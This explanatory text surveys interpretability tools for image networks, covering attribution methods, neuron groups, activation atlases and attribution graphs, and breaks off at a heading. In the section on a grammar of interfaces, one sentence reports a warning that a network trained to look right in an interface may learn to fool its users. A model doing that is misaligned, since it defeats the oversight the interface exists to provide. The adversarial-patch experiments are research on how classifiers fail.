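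To make the snouts match, the program finds six groups of similar activations and gives each group a shared image. Every picture is then a blend of its own image, weighted 0.7, and the shared images of its groups, weighted 0.5. Each picture could still turn into anything, but neighbours with similar activations now tend to look alike. Some of the smoothness of a finished grid therefore comes from the drawing method rather than from the network.

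The pictures also don't show how strongly the network responded. Multiplying all 528 activations by ten does not change which picture scores highest, so a patch of blank wall can get a picture as vivid as the one for the dog's face. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore scales the area of each cell with the magnitude of its activations (the square root of the sum of their squares), so cells with weak activations appear smaller.

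Grids from several layers show how the network's representation of one photograph changes from earlier to later layers. For a picture of a puppy and a kitten, the blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes simple combinations of edges, then rich textures and three-dimensional structure, and finally ears, snouts, heads and legs. Catalogues of single channels show a similar progression, but the grids tie it to places in a particular image. However, the user can't tell what each channel contributed, and every new photograph needs its own round of optimisation.

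### Pictures or words

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues against replacing each channel's icon with a label such as "floppy ear" or "fur", because words lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ slightly in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn distinctions that people have never made and so have no words for.

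Recent work suggests that words describe neurons better than this argument implies. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, the early area V1 and the later area V4, using computer models that predict how each neuron responds to an image. For each neuron, they picked the 15 images that excited it most out of 1.2 million. A language model turned captions of these images into a short description, and an image generator drew new pictures from it. The models predicted that the new pictures would drive 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because the V1 features are too simple and fine-grained to put into words.

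This does not settle the question of the floppy ears. Two neurons that prefer slightly different ears could both pass the test with the description "floppy ear", because passing requires only a strong response. Lad and colleagues compared how similar the neurons' activity was with how similar their descriptions were, and the two matched only partially. Turning the descriptions back into images recovered some of what the text had lost. They call the descriptions lossy but faithful in meaning, which is consistent with the claim that pictures carry something extra.

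*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses both words and generated pictures to label neurons in a vision network. A language model proposes a concept as a neuron's label, an image generator draws five pictures of that concept, and the method measures how strongly the neuron fires on them. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better label, and this repeats for ten rounds. One neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the concepts found this way were missing from the fixed word lists that earlier methods relied on. The user gets the label, the pictures and a record of every concept tried.

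The labels did well at separating pictures that excite the neuron from comparison images, scoring between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well an image matched the label was only about 0.03 to 0.08. A separate model judged the match, and its errors would lower the correlation. Even so, a label that produces strong responses can evidently be a poor predictor of how the neuron responds to other images.

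Even with icons, people seldom do without words. The blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says the benefit of icons is that we can see that "the floppy ear detector fired", but "floppy ear detector" is a verbal label. Each reader has to name the icon, and two readers may choose different names, though they can look at the same picture and argue about it.

### What the icons leave out

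Icons share the labels' weakness on ordinary images. An optimised picture shows an extreme case of what activates a channel, whereas a search through real photographs can also find weak and moderate cases. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the extreme cases matter in ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then calculated the share of the total change that came from the photographs that activated the channel most.

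| Photographs that activate the channel most | First convolution | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 10% of photographs account for about 30% of the effect, and for nearly 40% in the last layers. They would account for 10% if every photograph counted equally, so strong activations matter more than others. But more than two-thirds of a typical channel's effect comes from photographs outside the top 10%.

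This is harmless when weaker activations are responses to weaker versions of the same thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines channels in mixed3b that detect curves. The photographs that activate them moderately mostly contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle, so a picture of a clean curve is a fair summary. But Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last group of layers responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. An icon of a ski slope would show what activates the neuron most but leave out the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

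A semantic dictionary avoids part of this problem because it shows a channel's icon only where that channel is among the four strongest. But a channel that is strong compared with the others at that position may still be weak compared with its own activations elsewhere. Even a featureless patch of sky has four strongest channels, and short bars are then the only sign that their icons may not apply.

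The list of four is also very short. For mixed4d, it keeps 784 of the 103,488 activations, less than 1%. Suppose that four channels at some position fire at 500 and another forty at 300. The dictionary would show only 2,000 of the total activation of 14,000, and the user couldn't tell that the other forty channels had fired. Anyone running the code can raise the limit by changing one number, but this adds more icons to look at for each of the 196 positions.

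Polysemantic neurons cause a worse problem, because a single icon can be misleading. Olah and colleagues found no shared feature to explain why channel 55 of mixed4e responds to both cats and cars. If its icon looks mainly like a cat, the dictionary will put a cat over the bonnet of a car. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that such neurons begin to appear in mixed4d, the layer that Lucid's dictionary uses in its demonstration. By mixed5b, most of the pictures are nonsensical collages. The appendix advises also checking a channel's diverse pictures and real photographs.

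*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that semantic dictionaries depend on neurons meaning roughly the same thing from one image to the next. It suggests showing several diverse pictures per neuron, or building the dictionary from combinations of neurons that separate the meanings better. Work on language models has taken up the idea of giving one unit several explanations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes one feature of GPT-2 XL as responding to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

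*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an interface for examining models that answer questions about images, replaces neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turns the 1,024 numbers at each image patch into 32,768 features, which tend to have clearer meanings than neurons do. For each word of the model's answer, the interface ranks the features that were most active in the parts of the image the model attended to. It illustrates each feature with real images instead of optimised icons. This brings back the old difficulty that real images contain things the feature may not respond to.

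In one example, a model was asked whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand. Features for knitted gloves were active, but the model answered that the cup was on a surface. It answered correctly once Lim and colleagues reworded the question to mention a mitten. The image-processing part of the model had registered the gloves, but a display of active features alone cannot show that this didn't lead to the right answer.

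## How an interface links channels to a predicted class

A channel can fire strongly without affecting the network's answer, so an interface that explains a prediction needs an estimate of how much each channel raised or lowered the class's logit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the same simple estimate in all its interfaces. The program multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit rises when that activation rises. Adding up the products over all positions gives the channel's attribution to the class:

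R[c, k] = sum over positions i, j of A[i, j, c] · ∂z(k)/∂A[i, j, c]

As before, A[i, j, c] is an activation and z(k) is a logit. This approximation treats the logit as a linear function of the activations. If the logit really were linear, setting the channel's activations to zero would lower it by R.

For example, a floppy-ear channel might fire at only one position, with an activation of 4, where the gradient is 0.5 for Labrador retriever and −0.1 for tiger cat. The channel's attribution is then 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to Labrador and 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4 to tiger cat, a difference of 2.4 in Labrador's favor. If the approximation holds, the softmax formula implies that this channel multiplies the ratio of Labrador's probability to tiger cat's by e^2.4, or about 11.

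A Lucid notebook prints real attribution values for a photograph of a dog and a cat. The values are for six groups of neurons in mixed4d instead of single channels, but the calculation is the same. The notebook numbers the groups from left to right by where they peak in the photograph. The last column is the first attribution minus the second.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Net towards Labrador |
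|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Group 3 counts against both animals, but more heavily against the cat, so it favours Labrador in the comparison. Group 4 supports both about equally, so a display of net evidence would hardly show it, even though it may help the network tell pets from furniture.

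### Pointing and clicking

The opening figure of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes this comparison for single channels. It shows an icon for each mixed4d channel with high attribution to the classes in question. In the version that accompanies the blog post of the same name, the icons have scores for net evidence between Labrador retriever and tiger cat. Pointing at an icon shows a heatmap of where in the photograph that channel fired.

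The heatmap shows a channel's activations, while the score beside it is an attribution, and the places where a channel activates can differ from the places where it affects the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found that in ResNet-50, a channel's contributions to the output were consistently concentrated in fewer places than its activations. Part of a bright heatmap may therefore have had no effect on the class. Olah and colleagues wrote that an interface should not lead its users to wrong conclusions about the model, and their own figure could do more to prevent this one.

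In a second interface, Olah and colleagues compute the attribution of each position in a hidden layer to all 1,000 classes, which gives 196,000 numbers for mixed4d. The interface compresses the 1,000 numbers at each position into a few that it can show as a colour, and lays the colours over an activation grid. The colours do not name any class, so the user has to point at a position to see which classes it supports most. A conventional saliency map instead highlights the pixels that most affected the score of one class. Olah and colleagues object that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and that such a map covers only one class at a time.

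Both interfaces also connect hidden layers to each other, using the same formula with an activation in a higher layer in place of the logit. Pointing at a position in one layer highlights the related positions in the others. Clicking a channel shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it supports most. A user might go from a floppy-ear channel down to a fur texture or up to a dog's head. Each click shows only the strongest links, and according to the article, checking the many channels with small effects would take a person hours.

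### The max-pooling fix

Max pooling makes maps of positions noisy because backpropagation gives the whole gradient to the neuron with the largest activation in each neighbourhood. Suppose a neighbourhood contains the activations 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 0, and a gradient of 1 arrives from the layer above. The neuron at 3 gets 1 and the neuron at 2.9 gets 0, although a tiny change to the photograph could reverse their order.

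For its maps of positions, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead divides the gradient in proportion to the activations. In this example, the four neurons get 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 and 0. The program also cancels the checkerboard pattern that pooling leaves in the gradient. These changes make the maps much easier to read, but the maps then show the gradient of a slightly smoother network rather than the exact gradient of the trained one.

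### Inputs that matter but have no gradient

A more serious objection is that the linear approximation can assign zero attribution to inputs that produce the output. Consider a tiny network whose output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so the output is capped at 1, and a small change to either input leaves it there. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both attributions, even though the output would be 0 if a and b were both 0.

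Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network of this kind to show that removing one input at a time also fails. When *a* is removed, the output is min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1. Something similar could easily happen in InceptionV1, which has several floppy-ear detectors. If any one of them were enough to produce the later layers' response, the interface could give all of them an attribution near zero and leave them out of its list.

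A small gradient can be misleading even when it isn't zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which levels off as x increases. The output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Activation times gradient is therefore also 0.034, so an input responsible for the whole rise looks almost irrelevant.

The method can also give too much credit. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs x − 10 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but activation times gradient credits x with 10.1. The remaining −10 belongs to the unit's constant term, which the interfaces do not show. At x = 9.9 the credit is zero, so a small change in the photograph could move a channel from zero credit to the top of the list.

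A common remedy is to measure gradients at more than one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires that an input get some credit if changing it alone changes the output, which plain gradients do not guarantee. Its method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image, gradually changes it into the photograph and adds up the gradients along the way. In the min(1, a + b) example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input gets 0.5, and the two add up to the output.

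Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend this to hidden units with a measure they call conductance. For a hidden neuron with activation y, it is

conductance = ∫ (∂z(k)/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα, for α from 0 to 1

where α says how far the photograph has faded in. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the class's score for the photograph and its score for the baseline. Activation times gradient has no such property. On the other hand, conductance needs many gradient calculations per photograph, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images for that reason. The answer also depends on the choice of baseline.

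### Is the approximation good enough?

Olah and colleagues discuss this kind of objection as path-dependence. In the min(1, a + b) example, whichever of a and b rises to 1 first gets all the credit. They suggest that interfaces could show how much an attribution depends on the path. But they do not think the problem dominates, because the relationship between adjacent layers is "essentially linear" and because, in their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the input pixels.

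The first reason holds exactly for the last step of InceptionV1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the averaged channels of mixed5b, so activation times gradient gives each channel's exact contribution. The reason also holds for any single filter before the network replaces negative totals with zero.

It is weaker for the layers that the interfaces connect. Of the 528 channels in mixed4d, only the 112 from 1×1 filters are one filter away from mixed4c. The 3×3 and 5×5 filters work on the output of smaller filters inside the module, which have their own cut-off at zero, and the remaining channels come after max pooling. Three more modules lie between mixed4d and the logits, so the effects of redundant detectors could be masked at many points.

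The second reason is based on experience, and the article reports no measurements for it. The closest test comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who used the same network design. For each of 100 photographs, they removed highly ranked channels one at a time and recorded how far the top class's logit fell. The drop correlated at 0.92 with activation times gradient, 0.79 with conductance and only 0.07 with activation alone. This is strong evidence against ranking channels by activation alone. It is weaker evidence for using the gradient because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, removing one channel at a time is almost the same calculation as taking a gradient. Removing channels one at a time also cannot detect the redundancy in the min(1, a + b) example.

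Another of their tests does not have this bias. They trained small classifiers to distinguish five ImageNet classes using only the channels that each method ranked highest, and averaged the results over four sets of classes. With five channels, accuracy was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for activation times gradient and 46.5% for activation. With twenty channels, it was 87.8%, 84.4% and 60.5%. Activation times gradient therefore finds many of the useful channels but misses some that conductance finds.

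Short lists are also defensible, because removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of 5,484, was enough to change the network's prediction. Only 3 of the 100 photographs required removing more than ten. These results make a channel near the top of the list a good lead. A channel's absence from the list is much weaker evidence that it is unimportant, because the list can also omit a redundant detector.

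### A grammar of interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats the attribution method as replaceable, with linear approximation as one option. Its grammar describes an interface as a set of elements, each with content, such as activations or attributions, and a presentation style, such as icons or a heatmap. The content belongs to a substrate, a network layer divided into "atoms" such as positions, channels or neurons. Operations transform the content, for instance by keeping only the channels that support a certain class.

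| Interface | Content | Atoms | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | activations | neurons | icons |
| Saliency map for 1,000 classes | attribution | positions | colours over an activation grid |
| Channel view | attribution | channels | icons |

Changing one entry in the table gives a different interface, and the article uses this to propose interfaces that nobody had built. One uses the training photographs as a substrate, so a user could ask which photographs trained the network to fire its floppy-ear detectors, or to count floppy ears towards "Labrador retriever". Another uses the network's weights as a substrate, so that people could give feedback on how the network reaches a decision, and training could act on that feedback. Olah and colleagues warn that a network trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the interface's users.

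The grammar is good for generating designs but doesn't provide a way to evaluate them. For example, it allows a heatmap of activations next to an attribution score, even though that combination can mislead.

### From lists of channels to graphs

In the 2018 interfaces, a user finds the connections between layers one click at a time. *Summit* (2019), which cites *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as an inspiration, draws many of them at once in an "attribution graph". Each layer is a row of feature visualisations, one for each channel important for a class, and thicker lines between the rows mean greater influence. The graph summarises a whole class, while the Labrador example concerns a single photograph.

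In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic returned to studying single inputs, using attribution graphs for language models. A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, much as InceptionV1 computes one for every class. The graph has the prompt at the bottom, the active features in the middle, and a logit node for each likely next token at the top. The features come from a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce what certain blocks of the model do, using only a few active features at a time.

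A line from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the rate at which it raises the target's input. This is activation times gradient again. The difference is that Ameisen and colleagues make the relationship linear before they measure it. The transcoder takes the place of the blocks that would bend the line, and the program holds fixed the model's attention (which determines how information moves between tokens) and its rescaling of activations. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of the lines leading into it. Two redundant features that feed the same node both keep their lines, unlike a and b in the min(1, a + b) example.

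The drawback is that the graph describes a stand-in for the model. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears as "error nodes", which have effects but no explanation. Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller model with its blocks fully replaced and no correction for errors. Its most likely next token matched the original model's for only half of the test prompts.

One of their examples resembles the comparison of Labrador and tiger cat. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. Features for sport in general raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The name activates features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Like group 4 in the table of neuron groups, the general sport features support both answers and do little to decide between them.

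A language model has far more possible outputs than an image classifier has classes, so the graph can include only a few. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses enough logit nodes to cover 95% of the probability, or the top ten if that is fewer. The features need trimming too. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compare a 236-node graph, which has a completeness score of 0.87, with a 55-node graph, which scores 0.70. The score measures the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. Users can click a node to follow its connections, select nodes to study, and merge similar features into one box.

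Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by suppressing features in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much less well over many layers. Because they hold attention fixed, the graphs can also leave out what a reader wants to know. For example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the prompt but does not explain how the model identified B as the correct option.

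People outside Anthropic can make such graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that uses the same browser interface as the original work. Anthropic also released graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for interesting circuits.

### Attribution graphs for images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images and text and answers in text, so its logit nodes are still tokens. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to networks that only process images, mainly CLIP's image encoder, to study how they recognise an abstract idea like "angry", which has no appearance of its own. The test images are simple icons, such as a face with flames.

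The program starts at the logit for "angry" and works backwards through transcoder features. It gives the logit a credit of 1 and passes it back along the lines with positive weights, in proportion to those weights. A node with incoming lines of weight 3 and 1 passes three-quarters of its credit to the first source and a quarter to the second. Much of the credit went to features in the early and middle layers, mostly those for colours and simple shapes, while features for objects received a growing share in later layers. For icons that consisted mainly of the written word, the credit followed a distinct route through features for text.

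Ding and colleagues then added random noise to the features with the most credit. When those features accounted for half the credit, fairly strong noise cut the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh. Adding noise to a matched random selection of features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller, so the high-credit features in the graph do matter.

The names of the features are less certain. A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and the program names features only from that list. A feature that responds to both red and circles becomes "red" whenever the icon has no circle. The path from "fire" to "angry" is therefore bound to look plausible for its icon. Because the program ignores negative lines, the graph cannot show evidence against a concept, unlike the comparison of Labrador and tiger cat.

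Melander and colleagues keep the network's own channels and measure how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributes to the top logit for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They use integrated gradients, with ten steps from baseline to photograph, because they consider activation times gradient too noisy. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, which again suggests that many active channels contribute little to the prediction.

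They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find sets of channels that tend to act together. Removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two sets most closely tied to the class "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Sets found in contributions worked better for this than sets found in activations. The same was true in a vision transformer, though removing channels worked less well there overall.

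They found that in the early layers of ResNet-50, channels that raised the top logit strongly in some places also tended to lower it strongly in others. The 2018 channel view can hide these effects because it adds up each channel's attributions over the whole photograph. If a channel contributes 3.0 around the dog's ear and −2.8 along the edge of the sofa, its total is 0.2, and the interface would rank it below a channel that contributes 0.5 in one place and nothing elsewhere. Showing the positive and negative totals separately would avoid this, but every icon would need a second number.

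## How thousands of units are reduced to a readable view

The simplest way to reduce the 103,488 activations of mixed4d is to rank the channels and show only the top few, which drops the rest. The alternative is to merge units that behave alike and show each group as one item. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, this should work because many channels and positions fire together and many others hardly fire at all. Merging also loses information, so a designer has to decide which differences to drop. Location, for example, matters much more in a single photograph than in a summary of a million.

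### Neuron groups for one photograph

For a single photograph, Olah and his co-authors used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method that approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two much smaller ones. The program first flattens the block of activations into a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then searches for two matrices without negative entries, M and Q, such that

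A ≈ M · Q

with the smallest possible sum of squared errors. For six groups, the shapes are as follows.

| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the activations | 196 positions | 528 channels | 103,488 |
| M, the maps | 196 positions | 6 groups | 1,176 |
| Q, the recipes | 6 groups | 528 channels | 3,168 |

M and Q together contain 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original. Each column of M maps where one group is present in the photograph, and the matching row of Q lists how much each channel contributes to that group. The reader sees only six coloured maps and six icons. The program makes each icon by running feature visualisation on a row of Q. The six groups that counted for or against "Labrador retriever" in Lucid's dog and cat example come from this method.

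Suppose one group gives the floppy-ear channel a weight of 2 and the fur channel a weight of 1. Where the group's map has the value 3, the group accounts for an activation of 6 in the ear channel and 3 in the fur channel. Where the map has the value 1, it accounts for 2 and 1. If the fur channel fires at 4 at that second position, another group has to supply the missing 3, or the summary loses that activation. Small objects can also disappear, because the method minimises the total error. A buckle that weakly excites a few channels at one position may not get a group.

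Activations in InceptionV1 are never negative after the cut-off at zero, so the ban on negative entries suits them. The ban also means that groups can add to each other but not cancel. Without it, six groups could reproduce the activations more accurately, but Olah and colleagues report that in their experience the groups then seem less independent and less meaningful, though they give no measurements of this.

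The program can factorise gradients or attributions as well as activations. Groups from the gradients would describe what could change the network's behaviour, and groups from the attributions would describe what caused its current output. The published diagram uses activations, so a group that covers half the photograph may still have little effect on the classification.

Groups in different layers don't automatically fit together. To make them fit, the program can split each activation in the lower layer among the groups of the higher layer, in proportion to the size of its attribution to each. If a curve channel fires at 4, with an attribution of 3 to a "head" group and −1 to a "grass" group, the program replaces the 4 with two entries, 3 and 1. It factorises the larger matrix that results, then merges the copies of each channel. Olah and his co-authors weren't confident that this was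 the best method.

The program has to compute new groups for every photograph, because the groups describe combinations that occurred in that photograph. Six groups computed from a picture of a puppy would leave out most of what the network detects in a picture of an ambulance. The third group in one photograph is also unrelated to the third group in another, so users can't become familiar with the groups over time as they can with channels. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning one set of features for all images.

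### Building an activation atlas

An activation atlas summarises what a layer does across a very large set of images. Shan Carter and four colleagues at Google and OpenAI introduced it in the Distill article *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They compare channels to the 26 letters of the alphabet: seeing how letters commonly combine into words gives a better idea of what English can express than the letters do. An atlas therefore shows combinations of channels that occur in real images. The program builds it in six steps:

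1. It runs one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. From each image it keeps the activations at one random position, avoiding the edges. For mixed4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. UMAP, an algorithm for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat surface, turns each list into a point and tries to place similar lists close together.
3. The program lays a grid over the points.
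4. It averages the lists in each cell, channel by channel.
5. It makes a feature visualisation of each average.
6. It also averages each cell's attributions to the 1,000 classes, and labels the cell with the class it supports most.

The team found that 100,000 activations were often enough. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a Lucid notebook that reproduces the method on a smaller scale, uses that number and a 20-by-20 grid. It leaves cells with ten or fewer activations empty.

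The fifth step needs a special objective. The objective for activation grids is the dot product h · v, where v is now the cell's average and h is the list of activations that the new picture produces. A picture can score well on this by exciting the network very strongly in roughly the right way. The atlas instead uses

score = (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions. In the notebook n is 4. A picture with a dot product of 10 and a cosine of 0.5 then scores about 0.6, while one with a dot product of 8 and a cosine of 0.9 scores about 5.2. The program also corrects for channels that tend to fire together, which improves the pictures for reasons the team did not fully understand.

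A finer grid shows more detail. Distill's viewer offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320 cells, and an automatic setting that changes the grid as the user zooms in. With a million activations, the coarsest grid averages about 2,500 per cell and the finest about ten. A combination that occurs in one in 100,000 samples would appear about ten times. On the coarsest grid, its cell would probably contain thousands of other activations, so the cell's icon would look like them.

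When users filter the atlas by class, cells that contribute little to that class fade out. The team also built separate atlases for single classes by discarding the other activations and rearranging the rest. They preferred t-SNE, an older alternative to UMAP, for these atlases.

There are two ways to decide which activations belong to a class. The stricter way keeps an activation only if it supports that class more than any other. For "snorkel", this leaves ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. It can leave out activations for fish, which may support a fish class more than "snorkel" but still count towards "snorkel". The other way keeps every activation with a large enough attribution to the class, even if it supports another class more.

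### What the atlases showed

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and water. The water region supports the labels "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", although no animals are visible in the icons. "Hippopotamus" and "stingray" are mixed together there, so the layer doesn't clearly separate lakes from the sea. Another region shows people, although ImageNet has very few classes for them. The labels in that region are for things people wear, use or do, such as "bow tie", "hammer" and "basketball". The people in the icons have a uniform skin colour, which the team suspected reflects the training photographs.

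Some paths across the map seem meaningful, such as one from a single person to a crowd or one from sharp to blurred foliage. These paths are weaker evidence about the network than they appear to be, because the team drew them on the finished map, and a line that is smooth there may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions.

Comparing layers shows how the network assembles a class. At mixed4c, sand and water are separate and both support "sandbar", but by mixed5b a single icon combines them. For "fireboat", the atlas of mixed4d highlights separate areas for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs the other parts to distinguish the two. A blog post also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives examples of single-class atlases, including one for "ibex" that contains horns and brown fur but also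 rocky hillsides.

The most useful findings came from comparing two similar classes. The team arranged activations from left to right by which class they favoured. Between "frying pan" and "wok", something like noodles appeared on the wok side. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", an icon on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same detector apparently responds to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

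To test this, the team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". They then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images. When the team chose the most effective size and corner for each image, the success rate rose to about one in two. According to OpenAI, the noodles worked 45% of the time, and some other patches worked up to 93% of the time.

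The team compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it didn't work just by covering part of the original object. This test is good evidence that the pasted objects themselves push the network towards the other class. It didn't include other everyday objects, so it doesn't show how much the atlas helped in choosing the ones used. The team also notes that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patches, that some icons lead to patches that do nothing, and that they tested only one network. Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network work much more reliably.

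The noodles and the baseball cause different kinds of mistake. A baseball resembles part of a shark, and one detector responds to both. Noodles look nothing like a wok, but the team suspected that woks in the training photographs contained noodles more often than frying pans did. OpenAI considers the noodle error more interesting because a model can also become unfair to groups of people by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer.

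### Where an atlas can mislead

An atlas can only show combinations that occur in its sample. It also doesn't show that these combinations are built from shared parts. A user who sees a dog's head and a beach cannot tell from the map how the layer would respond to a new mixture of the two, or which channels they share.

The layout depends on choices that have little to do with the network, such as whether to use UMAP or t-SNE and with what settings. Flattening the activations into two dimensions can also put dissimilar ones in the same cell, and their average may then be unlike anything the network produces. Grouping the activations directly with a clustering algorithm would avoid this. The team tried three such algorithms but thought the resulting pictures were worse, and clusters don't provide a map that users can zoom into.

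The atlases of two layers don't line up either, so leaves may be at the top of one and the bottom of the other. The same is true of two slightly different networks, so the article calls atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step. Making an atlas takes several minutes to several hours.

### Summit: a whole class as a graph

Summit, from a group at Georgia Tech, shows the links between layers that an activation atlas leaves out. Its attribution graphs cover the nine Inception modules of InceptionV1 and draw on all 1.2 million ImageNet training images.

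To choose the channels for a class's graph, the program takes each channel's highest activation in each image. For each image, it lists the strongest channels in every layer until they account for about 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many of the class's images each channel is listed for. A channel listed for 900 tench photographs matters more in the graph for "tench" than one listed for 40.

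To find the links, the program measures how much each channel in one layer adds to each channel in the next. It applies the relevant slice of the filter to the lower channel and takes the largest value in the result. For each channel in the higher layer, it records the five lower channels that add the most, and again counts these over all the images. Because it records only the largest values, the graph doesn't show which channels suppress others.

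This still leaves a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links. To trim them, Summit uses personalised PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. A channel gets a high score if it was on many short lists or has strong links to other high-scoring channels. In each layer, the program keeps the highest-scoring channels that together account for about 7.5% of the layer's total score. Producing the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

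In the interface, channels that appeared on more short lists have larger icons. Pointing at an icon shows the ten real image patches that most activate the channel. A separate map places classes with similar channels near each other, and a sidebar lists the classes with the model's accuracy on each.

*Summit* reports that the graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish that the network classifies well, had many detectors for fingers, hands and people in its early layers, but none for fish or water. Detectors for fish and scales first appeared in mixed4d, which had none for eyes, faces or fins. The developers then checked the training photographs and found that most showed someone holding up the fish they had caught. The graph for lionfish, which have venomous spines, contained no people and relied mostly on stripes and quills.

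People often appear with tench in the training photographs, but this doesn't show that the network needs the people to recognize the fish. Despite the name "attribution graph", Summit chooses channels by how strongly they activate and never measures their effect on the class's logit. This is a serious gap, because activation alone predicted that effect poorly in tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues. Cropping the people out of the photographs or switching off the hand channels would have directly tested whether the network relies on them.

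Five channels kept appearing in the graphs of unrelated classes, so the developers removed them and computed the graphs again. One of the five, channel 67 of mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image whatever the image contains. A channel that fires for most tench photographs without affecting the classification would be much harder to spot than one that fires for everything.

Summit's developers evaluated it through such explorations of their own. In another, they compared black bears and brown bears and found that the graphs for the two classes share many channels up to the middle layers, then separate by the colour of the fur and face. They had shown the system to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned long-term studies with them, but *Summit* reports no user study.

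### ChannelExplorer: comparing classes by their activations

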